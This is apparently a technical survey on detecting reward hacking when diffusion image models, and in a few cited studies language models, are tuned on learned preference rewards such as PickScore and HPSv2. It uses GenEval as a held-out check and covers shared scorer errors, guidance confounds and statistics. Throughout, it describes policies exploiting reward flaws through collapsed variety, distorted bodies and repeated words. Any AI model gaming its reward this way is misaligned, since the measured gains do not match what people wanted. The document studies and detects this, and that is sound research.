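PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different people's choices but start from the same kind of CLIP network. Experiments on language models suggest that a shared starting point makes reward models less independent. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same labels, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary answers, all 25 were about equally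 accurate. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored that answer with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave it higher scores than those from other runs, and the gap remained at the largest size.

Using separate labels does not remove this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, one to tune a language model and one to measure the result. Both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the measured gap may understate the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models agreed less with one another as tuning went on, especially those from different pretraining runs. A covariance measured on ordinary outputs may therefore not hold for a heavily tuned policy.

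*Arena-T2I Hard* reports that PickScore tracks attractiveness far more than detailed faithfulness to the prompt. It attributes this to annotators giving an open-ended verdict and to CLIP's limited ability to reason about how objects and attributes combine. HPSv2 is also built on CLIP, and its annotators were told to put looks first, so it may share this error. If a policy tuned on HPSv2 starts to leave out objects or mix up their colours, PickScore may barely fall.

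However, the overlap is only partial. Clark and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2 makes images more colourful and less photorealistic. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. PickScore could therefore detect a policy that exploits HPSv2's bias toward strong colour. Because any errors shared with the reward would push a related scorer's score up, a fall in that score is good evidence of damage, while a rise is much weaker evidence of improvement.

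Published studies often treat a rise in several preference scores as evidence of real improvement. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Aesthetic Score, ImageReward or PickScore. Each run usually raised all three scores and HPSv2, which the paper interprets as an improvement in the model's overall ability. Errors shared by the scorers could produce the same pattern. *VARD* (2025), another tuning method, uses HPSv2 as its check on the grounds that the other three scorers also come from human preference learning. That common origin makes HPSv2 relevant but also less independent of the reward.

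*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) tunes on ImageReward and checks with Aesthetic Score. This pair is better separated because the two have different backbones and labels. But Aesthetic Score doesn't measure whether an image matches the prompt, so a policy that generates beautiful images of the wrong things would pass.

Liu and colleagues suspected overlap in their own results. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty, once to render text correctly and once to raise PickScore, and scored both models on the same general prompts:

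| | Original model | Tuned on text rendering | Tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.13 | 6.15 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.79 | 23.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.15 | 3.57 |

All five scores fell after tuning on text rendering and rose after tuning on PickScore. Yet the PickScore policy had converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues say the quality scores probably held up because PickScore overlaps with the metrics. PickScore tuning may also have improved individual images while reducing their variety, and the average scores are consistent with both explanations.

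### GRPO-Guard's gold score

Combining several preference rewards does not necessarily solve the problem. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) modified Liu and colleagues' training method so that its limit on the size of updates works as intended. To measure reward hacking, they combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images, into a "gold score". They divided each score by the original model's score and averaged the three ratios, so the original model has a gold score of 1. They described the gold score as a measure of image quality alone.

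The term "gold" comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the gold model had labelled the proxy's training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adds that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy, because no limited network can fully capture human preferences. GRPO-Guard's gold score has neither property. None of its three components labelled the training data for PickScore, the proxy, and one of them, HPSv2, uses a CLIP network of the same size as PickScore's.

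Wang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore for 1,020 steps, using Liu and colleagues' method without a KL penalty. HPSv2 rose from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.46, which gave a gold score of 1.16. When they tuned on text rendering instead, the gold score fell to 0.88. They write in their set-up that PickScore shows "relatively minor reward hacking".

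In the images, however, the policy tuned on PickScore drew nearly the same face from different random seeds and distorted body proportions, which Wang and colleagues themselves call clear reward hacking. The human evaluation in *GRPO-Guard* covered only the policies tuned on GenEval and on text rendering, so no human ratings support the 1.16.

Averaging the components would cancel only the errors that differ between them, not the errors they share with PickScore. In the model above, if three checkers each have an error covariance of 0.8 with the reward, their average has the same covariance and still rises by $1.27d$. Afrin and Shihab express this limit as an effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with $\rho=0.8$ count as about 1.15 independent ones.

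Distorted bodies may be one such shared error, because all three components of the gold score are weak at detecting them. On Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and malformed images, HPS did little better than chance, UnifiedReward had an accuracy of 0.65, and ImageReward had an accuracy of 0.68.

The composite also combines scores as ratios to the original model's scores, which is a problem for ImageReward because its zero point is arbitrary and the ratio therefore has no fixed meaning. ImageReward's ratio of 1.32 accounts for about two thirds of the composite's 0.16 gain. For the older model in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which started at an ImageReward score of 0.11, choosing the best of 64 images by PickScore would give a ratio above 6.

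### GenEval under the same conditions

The developer controls whether GenEval's score is used in training, whether its prompts appear in the tuning data and whether it is used to choose checkpoints. Some developers train on GenEval directly, and it is then no longer a held-out benchmark. Whether GenEval shares labels, networks or errors with the reward depends mainly on GenEval's design.

Eyring and colleagues argue that GenEval's methods are unrelated to human preference rewards. This is largely true of the detector, Mask2Former, because its training labels mark objects and do not record which pictures people like. The single-object, two-object, counting and position tasks depend only on this detector. A VQA judge, which answers questions about an image, would be less independent of a reward like HPSv3, because both use vision-language models.

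GenEval's two colour tasks are less independent of the reward, because GenEval identifies colours with CLIP ViT-L/14, and PickScore and HPSv2 are built on a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14. The two models have different weights, and GenEval avoids CLIP's difficulty with whole scenes by cropping and masking objects. But related models may still make similar mistakes in matching colour words to pixels. Hong and colleagues found that tuning on HPS produces vivid, over-saturated colours, which might lead GenEval to classify a borderline object as the colour named in the prompt. The concern is smaller for ImageReward, which uses BLIP instead of CLIP.

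A developer can look for this effect by comparing the colour tasks with the other four. Eyring and colleagues' results allow such a comparison, and three of the four rewards they optimised use CLIP. These are the average gains in GenEval accuracy for their five image models:

| | Four tasks without CLIP | Two colour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| SD-Turbo | +0.15 | +0.11 |
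| SDXL-Turbo | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| HyperSDXL | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| FLUX-schnell | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only FLUX-schnell gained more on the colour tasks. If a shared CLIP error had caused most of the improvement, the other models should also have gained more on those tasks. The comparison is rough, because an image passes attribute binding only if the detector finds both objects, so drawing objects better also raises that score.

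Scorers can also share an error without sharing labels or a backbone. Hong and colleagues tested the object detector Grounding DINO on their pairs of clean and malformed images, and it gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. GenEval uses a different detector, Mask2Former, but likewise checks only whether the detector recognises the required objects, not whether they are well formed. A policy can therefore distort a tennis racket without losing GenEval points, as long as the detector still recognises it as a racket.

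## Running the comparison and reading the result

To test a tuning run for reward hacking, a developer scores the original model and several checkpoints on both the training reward and GenEval, then plots one score against the other. Every model has to use the same prompts, seeds, resolution, sampler and guidance, because a difference in any of these can change both scores even without tuning.

### The procedure

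1. Choose the checkpoints before looking at any GenEval scores. Include the original model, and space the others so that the reward rises by a similar amount from one to the next.
2. Generate four images for each of the 553 prompts with every model, using the same list of seeds.
3. Score these 2,212 images per model with both GenEval and the training reward.
4. Score the reward again on ordinary prompts that played no part in training.
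5. Plot the average reward on the horizontal axis and GenEval on the vertical axis, and join the points in training order.

In *DiffusionRVGE*, Wang and Pang (2026) describe a protocol that covers most of this. They tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels and evaluate it with a 40-step deterministic sampler and no guidance. They run GenEval with four images per prompt, and measure preference rewards on five images for each of 200 prompts from DrawBench, a varied prompt set.

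Computing the reward on the GenEval images as well takes little extra work, because the images already exist, and it helps in interpreting an unchanged GenEval score. If PickScore rises on DrawBench but not on GenEval's short, plain prompts, the policy may have changed very little on the prompts that GenEval tests, so an unchanged GenEval score would be weak evidence that the reward gain is harmless.

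The horizontal axis should show reward rather than training steps, because methods learn at different speeds. Wang and Pang's method took 38 GPU-hours to reach a PickScore of 23.5, and their reproduction of an earlier method took 98. A comparison after equal training time would therefore set a heavily optimised model against a lightly optimised one.

Several checkpoints are necessary because a benchmark score can rise and then fall, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the final score equals the starting score, comparing only those two would miss the rise and the fall.

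The reward values logged during training cannot replace step 3, because training images can differ from evaluation images. Liu and colleagues train on images made in 10 noisy steps, which shift colours and blur details, but evaluate on images made in 40 steps. A developer should also record which copy of the weights each score describes. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones, and the two copies' scores can differ by several points.

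### Classifier-free guidance

Guidance is the setting most likely to spoil the comparison. With classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at every denoising step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat v = v(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[v(x_t,c) - v(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

At $w=1$ the empty-prompt terms cancel, leaving the ordinary prediction without guidance. At $w=4.5$, a typical value for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the sampler moves 4.5 times as far in the direction given by the prompt.

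Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, scored this model both ways, with the same weights:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Text-rendering accuracy | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 |

If the original model generates images without guidance and the tuned checkpoint generates them with it, the checkpoint will show large gains on every measure, even if tuning did nothing. The reverse comparison would make a harmless tuning run seem to have badly damaged the model.

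The problem is harder when a method switches guidance off on purpose. Zheng and colleagues train and sample without it, partly because it needs a second prediction at every step, and they argue that reinforcement learning can take over its function. Their run on PickScore alone started at a GenEval score of 0.24 and ended at 0.53. That is a gain of 29 points over the unguided original and a loss of 10 points against the guided one. (A point here is 0.01 on GenEval's scale.)

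Both comparisons are correct. Comparing against the unguided original shows what training changed under fixed settings, while comparing against the guided original shows whether a user who already had the ordinary model would be better off. The first comparison alone is too lenient for detecting reward hacking, because guidance by itself raises PickScore by 1.83, about half of the 3.52 gained over the whole PickScore run, and raises GenEval by 39 points. A policy that learned to imitate guidance and then started to exploit PickScore could therefore still finish far above the unguided original's GenEval score of 0.24.

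The clearest design is to score both the original and the tuned model with and without guidance. Zheng and colleagues' figures include three of these four scores for the PickScore run, but not the score for the tuned model with guidance. If guidance still improves the tuned model a great deal, training has not replaced guidance. If guidance makes the tuned model worse, training has probably already produced most of the effect of guidance, and the fair comparison is between the tuned model without guidance and the original with it. Scoring intermediate checkpoints also helps, because if the model first learns to imitate guidance and then hacks the reward, its GenEval score should rise and then fall.

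Published tables can mix scores measured with and without guidance. Zheng and colleagues used guidance to measure GenEval for a model they had tuned on text rendering, which scored 0.54, but ran most of their other tuned models without it. When Wang and Pang reproduced that run without guidance, GenEval was 0.25. They also trained for fewer iterations, so guidance may not explain the whole gap, but the two scores should not be plotted on the same curve.

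Scores for the same model can differ between papers even when both use guidance. Liu and colleagues report 0.63 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 40 steps at 512 × 512 pixels. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.673 at the same resolution, with 28 steps and a guidance value of 4.5. This gap of about 0.04 is as large as many of the effects a cross-check is meant to detect, so the baseline has to come from the developer's own runs.

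### How large the sampling error is

GenEval uses a limited number of prompts and images, so its score would change somewhat if the test were repeated. Liu and colleagues' task scores for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are enough to estimate the size of this change.

If a share $p_t$ of the images in task $t$ are correct, a single verdict has variance $p_t(1-p_t)$. The task has $N_t$ prompts with four images each. If all these verdicts are independent, the standard error of the overall score is

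$$\mathrm{SE}(S) = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{6}\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{4N_t}}.$$

But some prompts are harder than others, so the four images for a prompt tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case where they always agree, four images carry no more information than one. The 4 then disappears from the formula, and the standard error doubles. The true value lies between these two cases:

| | Prompts | Score | Standard error, independent images (points) | Standard error, images always agree (points) |
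|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Two object | 99 | 0.78 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Counting | 80 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Colours | 94 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Position | 100 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Overall | 553 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and about the same size, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 1.2 to 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a 2-point fall from 0.63 to 0.61 could easily be chance.

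Scores on single tasks are noisier because each task has only 80 to 100 prompts. For counting, the standard error of a difference is between 4 and 8 points. If tuning changed nothing and the six tasks were independent, the chance that at least one would cross a 5% significance threshold is $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%. A change in one task is much more convincing if the developer predicted it or if it continues over several checkpoints.

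### Pairing by prompt

Because both models answer the same prompts, the comparison can be more precise than these figures suggest. If a prompt is hard for both models, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. For prompt $i$ of task $t$, let $d_{ti}$ be the tuned model's share of correct images minus the original's. The difference in overall score and its standard error are

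$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\bar d_t, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{6}\frac{s_t^2}{N_t}},$$

where $\bar d_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d_{ti}$ within the task. If each model's standard error is 1.8 points and their scores on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.7 within tasks, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to about 1.4. The calculation needs only the per-image results that GenEval already saves.

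Using the same seeds for both models can further reduce noise in the comparison, because both then start from the same random input. This helps most at early checkpoints, which still produce nearly the same picture as the original model from the same input. The match is never perfect, though, and Li and colleagues found that numerical rounding and how images are batched change the output even when the seed and weights are identical.

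They used this effect to measure noise on GenEval 2, a newer benchmark scored by a VQA judge. They scored each of 82 Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium checkpoints twice, with one image for each of 400 prompts. The two scores differed by −0.15 points on average, so there was no bias, but the differences had a standard deviation of 1.81. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a noise of about 1.3 points for a single score. For another model, FLUX.2-klein, the noise was 2.4 points. They calculated that using four images per prompt would reduce the noise to 0.6 points for Stable Diffusion and 1.2 for FLUX.

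These measurements keep the prompts fixed, whereas the standard errors in the table above also include variation from sampling different prompts. On GenEval's 553 prompts, changing only the seeds should give a standard error of at most about 0.9 points for this model. Generating more images per prompt reduces this seed noise but not the error from the choice of prompts. To reduce that error, a developer can generate extra prompts from GenEval's templates and report the results on them separately from the standard score.

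Scores also vary with a third factor, the training run. When Li and colleagues repeated the same training with three seeds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the standard deviation of the GenEval 2 scores ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the method and the feedback it used. Showing that tuning on PickScore generally lowers GenEval scores therefore requires several training runs, even if each checkpoint is measured precisely.

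### When GenEval rises with the reward

If the GenEval score rises by clearly more than the noise, the most likely explanation is that the tuned model follows prompts better, though the gain might have other causes. Exploiting errors in PickScore would not normally make a model draw exactly three clocks when asked for three, or put the horse on the correct side of the broccoli.

The first step is to rerun both models with the same script to rule out different settings. If the developer used GenEval to choose the checkpoint, or if prompts like GenEval's got into the tuning data, the gain should shrink on new seeds and on newly generated prompts about other objects.

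The tuned model may also make objects easier to detect without making the scenes more accurate. For example, if it draws objects larger and on plainer backgrounds, Mask2Former could find an umbrella that it missed in the original model's image. To check this, a person can look at the original model's images for prompts where the original failed and the tuned model passed. If many of those images were correct, part of the gain comes from fewer detector errors.

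A real improvement in composition can also come with damage that GenEval does not measure. Li and colleagues studied models that learn from a critic, a vision-language model that looks at each failed image and rewrites the prompt. In one test, they told the critic to always describe a vintage film photograph. One of the training methods then raised FLUX.2-klein's GenEval 2 score from 23.5 to 28.5, but the share of its images that another model judged to look like vintage film rose from 3.8% to 94.2%, although the prompts had not asked for that style. This bias came from a critic rather than a preference reward, but a reward that favours one look could have the same effect. A rising GenEval score is therefore good evidence about objects, counts, positions and colours, but weak evidence about everything else.

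### When GenEval stays level

An unchanged GenEval score is the hardest result to interpret, because very different runs can produce it. Tuning may have succeeded by improving lighting, texture or style, which GenEval doesn't measure, without changing composition. To check this, people can compare images from the two models without knowing which model made each one. If they prefer the tuned model's images about as often as the reward predicts, the gain is probably real.

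The policy may instead be exploiting the reward in a way that leaves the objects recognisable. For example, a loss of variety, as in Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, would not lower the GenEval score, because a model can pass every prompt with one picture repeated four times. The test already produces four images per prompt, so comparing each set from the original model with the tuned model's set is a quick way to look for lost variety.

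Because opposite changes in different tasks can cancel out, a developer should also read the six task scores before calling a result level.

The test may also be too imprecise to detect the change. With a paired standard error of 1.4 points, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a loss or gain of nearly 3 points. Reporting that interval is more informative than writing that the GenEval score "did not change".

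### When GenEval falls

A fall in GenEval while the reward keeps rising is the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of reward hacking. It has at least five other possible explanations:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | People prefer the original model's images, although the reward is higher for the tuned model's |
| A trade-off that people accept | People prefer the tuned model's images, although more of them have missing objects or wrong colours |
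| A style that the detector misreads | People find the required objects and colours in images that GenEval failed |
| Changed settings | The fall disappears when both models run with the same settings |
| Chance | The fall disappears with fresh seeds and newly generated prompts |
| General damage from training | A run with smaller updates reaches the same reward without the fall |

GenEval cannot separate the first two explanations, because the tuned model follows prompts less accurately in both cases. The explanations differ in what people want from the images, so raters should answer the same question as the people whose choices trained the reward. For HPSv2, whose annotators usually prioritized how an image looked over how well it matched the prompt, asking raters only about the match would test the policy against a different goal.

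In this comparison, images from a random sample of prompts show whether the tuned model is better or worse overall, which the definition of reward hacking depends on. Images from prompts where the GenEval score fell help explain the fall, but they make the tuned model look worse than it is because the developer selected them for their failures.

Researchers apply the same rule when they tune language models on preference rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on a learned reward for clinical counselling, and did the same for creative writing. They treated a drop in an outside benchmark while the reward kept rising as the signal of hacking. The counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 over the late checkpoints, and the writing benchmark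 fell from 58.9 to 56.0. Part of each drop is a selection effect, because the peak is the best of many noisy scores while the later figure is an average.

Baldo and colleagues use each benchmark to estimate the overall quality of the responses, so a decline is close to what they mean by hacking. The rule is harder to justify for GenEval, which tests only a few specific abilities. A lower GenEval score is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not establish hacking without evidence about what people prefer.

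### Task scores and failed images

The six task scores help narrow down the cause of a change. Single-object prompts are a useful control because they require little composition and the original model passes 98% of them. If that score drops by five points, well beyond its sampling error, the model is probably drawing malformed objects, using a style in which the detector cannot recognise objects, or running with different settings. If single-object accuracy stays the same while position and attribute binding scores fall, the policy can still draw recognisable objects but has become worse at arranging or colouring them.

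A decline in an overall score can be spread unevenly across its components. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling results, the overall score fell by 0.30 between the best checkpoint and the late ones, but the score for ethical and professional conduct fell by 0.15 and the score for communication problems specific to AI fell by 0.77.

The outputs can show what the policy learned to exploit. Baldo and colleagues found that the share of counselling replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and that almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Wang and Pang found that an image policy tuned only on text rendering often replaced the requested scene with large text on a flat background. They noticed this in the pictures, then ran a separate experiment that added image-quality terms to the reward.

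The most useful GenEval images to inspect are those whose verdict changed between the two models. Suppose that, after matching images by prompt and seed, 300 of the 2,212 images went from pass to fail and 190 went from fail to pass. The share of images marked correct has dropped by 110 out of 2,212, or 5.0 points. A person then checks a random sample from each group without knowing which model made which image. If one in five of the new failures is a correct picture that the detector misread, about 60 of the 300 losses are false. If all 190 gains are real, the corrected drop is 50 images, or 2.3 points, and scorer error would account for more than half of the original drop.

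Both groups need checking, because the detector also misreads the original model's images. Checking only the tuned model's failures would correct the detector errors that count against it and leave the errors in its favour. Checking some images that passed both times is also useful, since a malformed object can pass in both models' images and be much worse in one.

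## What GenEval showed when preference rewards were optimised

Optimising a preference reward has lowered GenEval scores in some experiments and raised them in others. The clearest fall comes from a checkpoint that Liu and colleagues released after tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore for about 4,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues scored this checkpoint and the original model, both with guidance:

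| | Original model | Tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.316 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.37 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Text-rendering accuracy | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.54 |

HPSv2.1, ImageReward, Aesthetic Score and UnifiedReward were not used in training, yet all four rose along with PickScore. A developer who used any of them as the outside check would have found no problem. But GenEval fell by 9 points, more than three times the largest standard error estimated earlier for such a difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

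The checkpoint probably comes from a run with a KL penalty, because its Aesthetic Score is 5.90, whereas Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a penalty reached 6.15. Their released text-rendering checkpoint also differs from their penalty-free run, with a PickScore of 22.41 instead of 21.79. If the checkpoint was trained with a penalty, the penalty did not prevent the fall in GenEval.

The other scores do not settle whether this is reward hacking. CLIPScore also fell slightly, but text rendering improved by 9 points, so the model did not get worse at following every kind of instruction. Zheng and colleagues do not report separate scores for GenEval's six tasks or a human comparison of the two models. The lower GenEval score could therefore still reflect a change of style that causes detection errors in Mask2Former, or a trade-off that people accept.

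The result is easy to overlook when researchers report each model only on the task it was tuned for. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the same checkpoint in a table that groups models by task, where the GenEval column is blank for the preference group. The checkpoint beats the original model on four of the five scores shown and is only slightly lower on the fifth, CLIPScore.

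### The same reward in other training runs

Several other runs tuned the same model on PickScore, this time without guidance in training or evaluation. The table combines the scores that Zheng and colleagues published with those from Wang and Pang, who also reproduced Zheng and colleagues' method from its official code:

| | Updates | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no guidance | | 20.51 | 0.24 |
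| Original model, with guidance | | 22.34 | 0.63 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, reproduced | 260 | 23.50 | 0.63 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, published | 2,000 | 24.03 | 0.53 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 4,000 | 23.62 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Pang's method | 200 | 23.99 | 0.65 |

Two runs of Zheng and colleagues' method suggest that GenEval rises and then falls. The score starts at 0.24, and is 0.63 after 260 updates in one run and 0.53 after 2,000 in the other, even though PickScore is higher at the later point. This fits a model that first learns to imitate guidance and then exploits PickScore, but different teams carried out the two runs.

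Models with nearly the same PickScore can have different GenEval scores. Wang and Pang's model has a PickScore of 23.99 and the published 2,000-update model has 24.03, but Wang and Pang's model scores 12 points higher on GenEval. It also scores 2 points higher than the original model with guidance, a difference small enough to be chance.

One possible reason is that the methods compare different kinds of images. Liu et al. and Zheng et al. compare images for the same prompt that start from different noise, so the images differ in layout as well as in detail. For PickScore, Wang and Pang instead compare images that branch off a single denoising path with very little added noise. These images should share most of their layout, so differences in PickScore would mainly reflect details such as lighting and texture. Training on those differences would then put little pressure on the model to change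 which objects appear or where they are. Wang and Pang tried both kinds of comparison, and theirs reached a higher PickScore. Scoring both resulting models on GenEval would test this explanation. Wang and Pang's model also received far fewer updates, which may have kept it closer to the original.

Experiments on faster generators also show that the training method matters. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that another method had compressed to generate images in a few steps. It tunes this model on a mixture of differentiable rewards and holds out GenEval 2. Such a model predicts the average direction over a long stretch of the denoising path, whereas the usual tuning methods are designed for models that predict the direction at a single point. Lin and colleagues tested three existing methods, both unchanged and adapted to average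 directions. With the same starting model and rewards, each adapted method reached a higher peak score on GenEval 2 than its unchanged version. Variants that used an auxiliary network to track the model's output often had larger drops in held-out scores.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses GenEval to check that a PickScore-tuned model has not hacked its reward. It reports better counting, spatial reasoning and attribute binding than Liu and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence against hacking, because the comparison is with another tuned model. If Liu and colleagues' method lowered the GenEval score by 9 points, a method that lowered it by 5 would look better even though it had also damaged the model. The PickScore training also used prompts from a GenEval-style training set, so the model was trained on the kinds of scenes in the test.

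### Preference training against detector training

Hong and colleagues tracked a wider set of scores throughout training. In separate runs, they tuned Janus-Pro, which both interprets and generates images, on HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. Another run combined HPS with the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

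In the HPS run, the HPS and Aesthetic scores rose while the detector's score and the prompt-matching score clearly fell. The scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the earlier steps. In the detector run, the detector's score rose steadily while HPS, Aesthetic Score and the image-quality score DeQA fell. Combining the two rewards gave smaller and steadier gains.

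In the HPS run, Grounding DINO was a held-out check. It serves a similar purpose to GenEval's detector, though the two are different, so the fall in its score is consistent with the fall in GenEval score after PickScore tuning. In both cases, the tuned model's images scored higher on the reward but depicted objects less accurately.

PickScore showed no consistent upward trend in any of these runs, including the one on HPS, even though the two rewards are built on the same kind of CLIP network and might be expected to rise together. Tuning Janus-Pro on HPS apparently produced gains that did not appear in PickScore, whereas HPSv2.1 rose when Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore. The usefulness of one preference reward as a check on another therefore depends on the policy and the training method as well as on the two rewards.

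Hong and colleagues also evaluated the tuned models on WISE, a benchmark in which the vision-language model GPT-4o rates each image. Its consistency score measures how well the image fits what the prompt calls for. They did this for two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
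| Tuned on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Tuned on the detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Tuned on HPS and the detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Tuning the smaller model on HPS raised consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, but the detector's score fell during training. The two outside tests give conflicting results on whether the model got better at following prompts.

Scores on WISE and on detector-based tests can move in opposite directions partly because the tests measure different abilities. WISE prompts often require general knowledge. For example, a good image for the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" shows mooncakes. One recognisable kind of object is enough to satisfy this prompt, whereas detector-based tests often require several objects in a particular arrangement. A model that learns to draw one subject clearly and neglects the others could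 therefore score higher on WISE and lower on detector-based tests.

The effect of HPS training also depends on the starting model. The 1B model was poor at the task, so clearer pictures may have made many unrecognisable objects recognisable. The 7B model already produced better images and had less to gain from added clarity. Its consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 under the same reward, so the 1B model's improvement does not show that HPS training generally helps models follow prompts.

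GPT-4o's consistency scores may also partly reflect appearance. It rated the small model's images as more realistic after HPS training, whereas Hong and colleagues describe HPS-trained images as over-saturated and unrealistic. When a model assesses the whole image, a strong overall impression can affect its score on a narrower question. An object detector checking for a bench avoids this problem but has other limitations.

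A third benchmark, scored by two fine-tuned vision-language models, showed almost no change after HPS training. The small model's prompt-matching score went from 0.506 to 0.507, compared with 0.537 after detector training. Across three outside tests of one reward on one model, one score fell, one rose and one barely changed. The detector's result is the most relevant for objects and their arrangement, which GenEval also measures.

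*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) describes a similar weakness in HPSv2.1. It cites DanceGRPO, an earlier tuning method, as showing that training on HPSv2.1 alone worsens other metrics, and it attributes this to biases in the reward's training data. It checks its own results only with other reward models, which leaves composition largely untested.

### Searching for better noise

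ReNO, the 2024 noise-search method by Eyring and colleagues, gives the opposite result. It uses generators that turn noise into an image in a single step, so it can compute how each change in the noise affects the reward without backpropagating through dozens of steps. For noise $\varepsilon$, prompt $c$ and generator $G$, each update is

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)\Big], \qquad K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

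The rewards $R_i$ are ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, with weights $\lambda_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K$ is largest when $\|\varepsilon\| = \sqrt{d-1}$, which is close to the typical length of a random noise vector with $d$ components, so it keeps the noise near that length. ReNO runs 50 updates, which takes 20 to 50 seconds, and returns the image with the highest reward from any step.

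GenEval rose for all five generators that Eyring and colleagues tried. These are the results for the smallest and largest of the Stable Diffusion and FLUX models among them:

| | SD-Turbo | SD-Turbo with ReNO | FLUX-schnell | FLUX-schnell with ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two object | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
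| Colours | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Position | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribute binding | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GenEval overall | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

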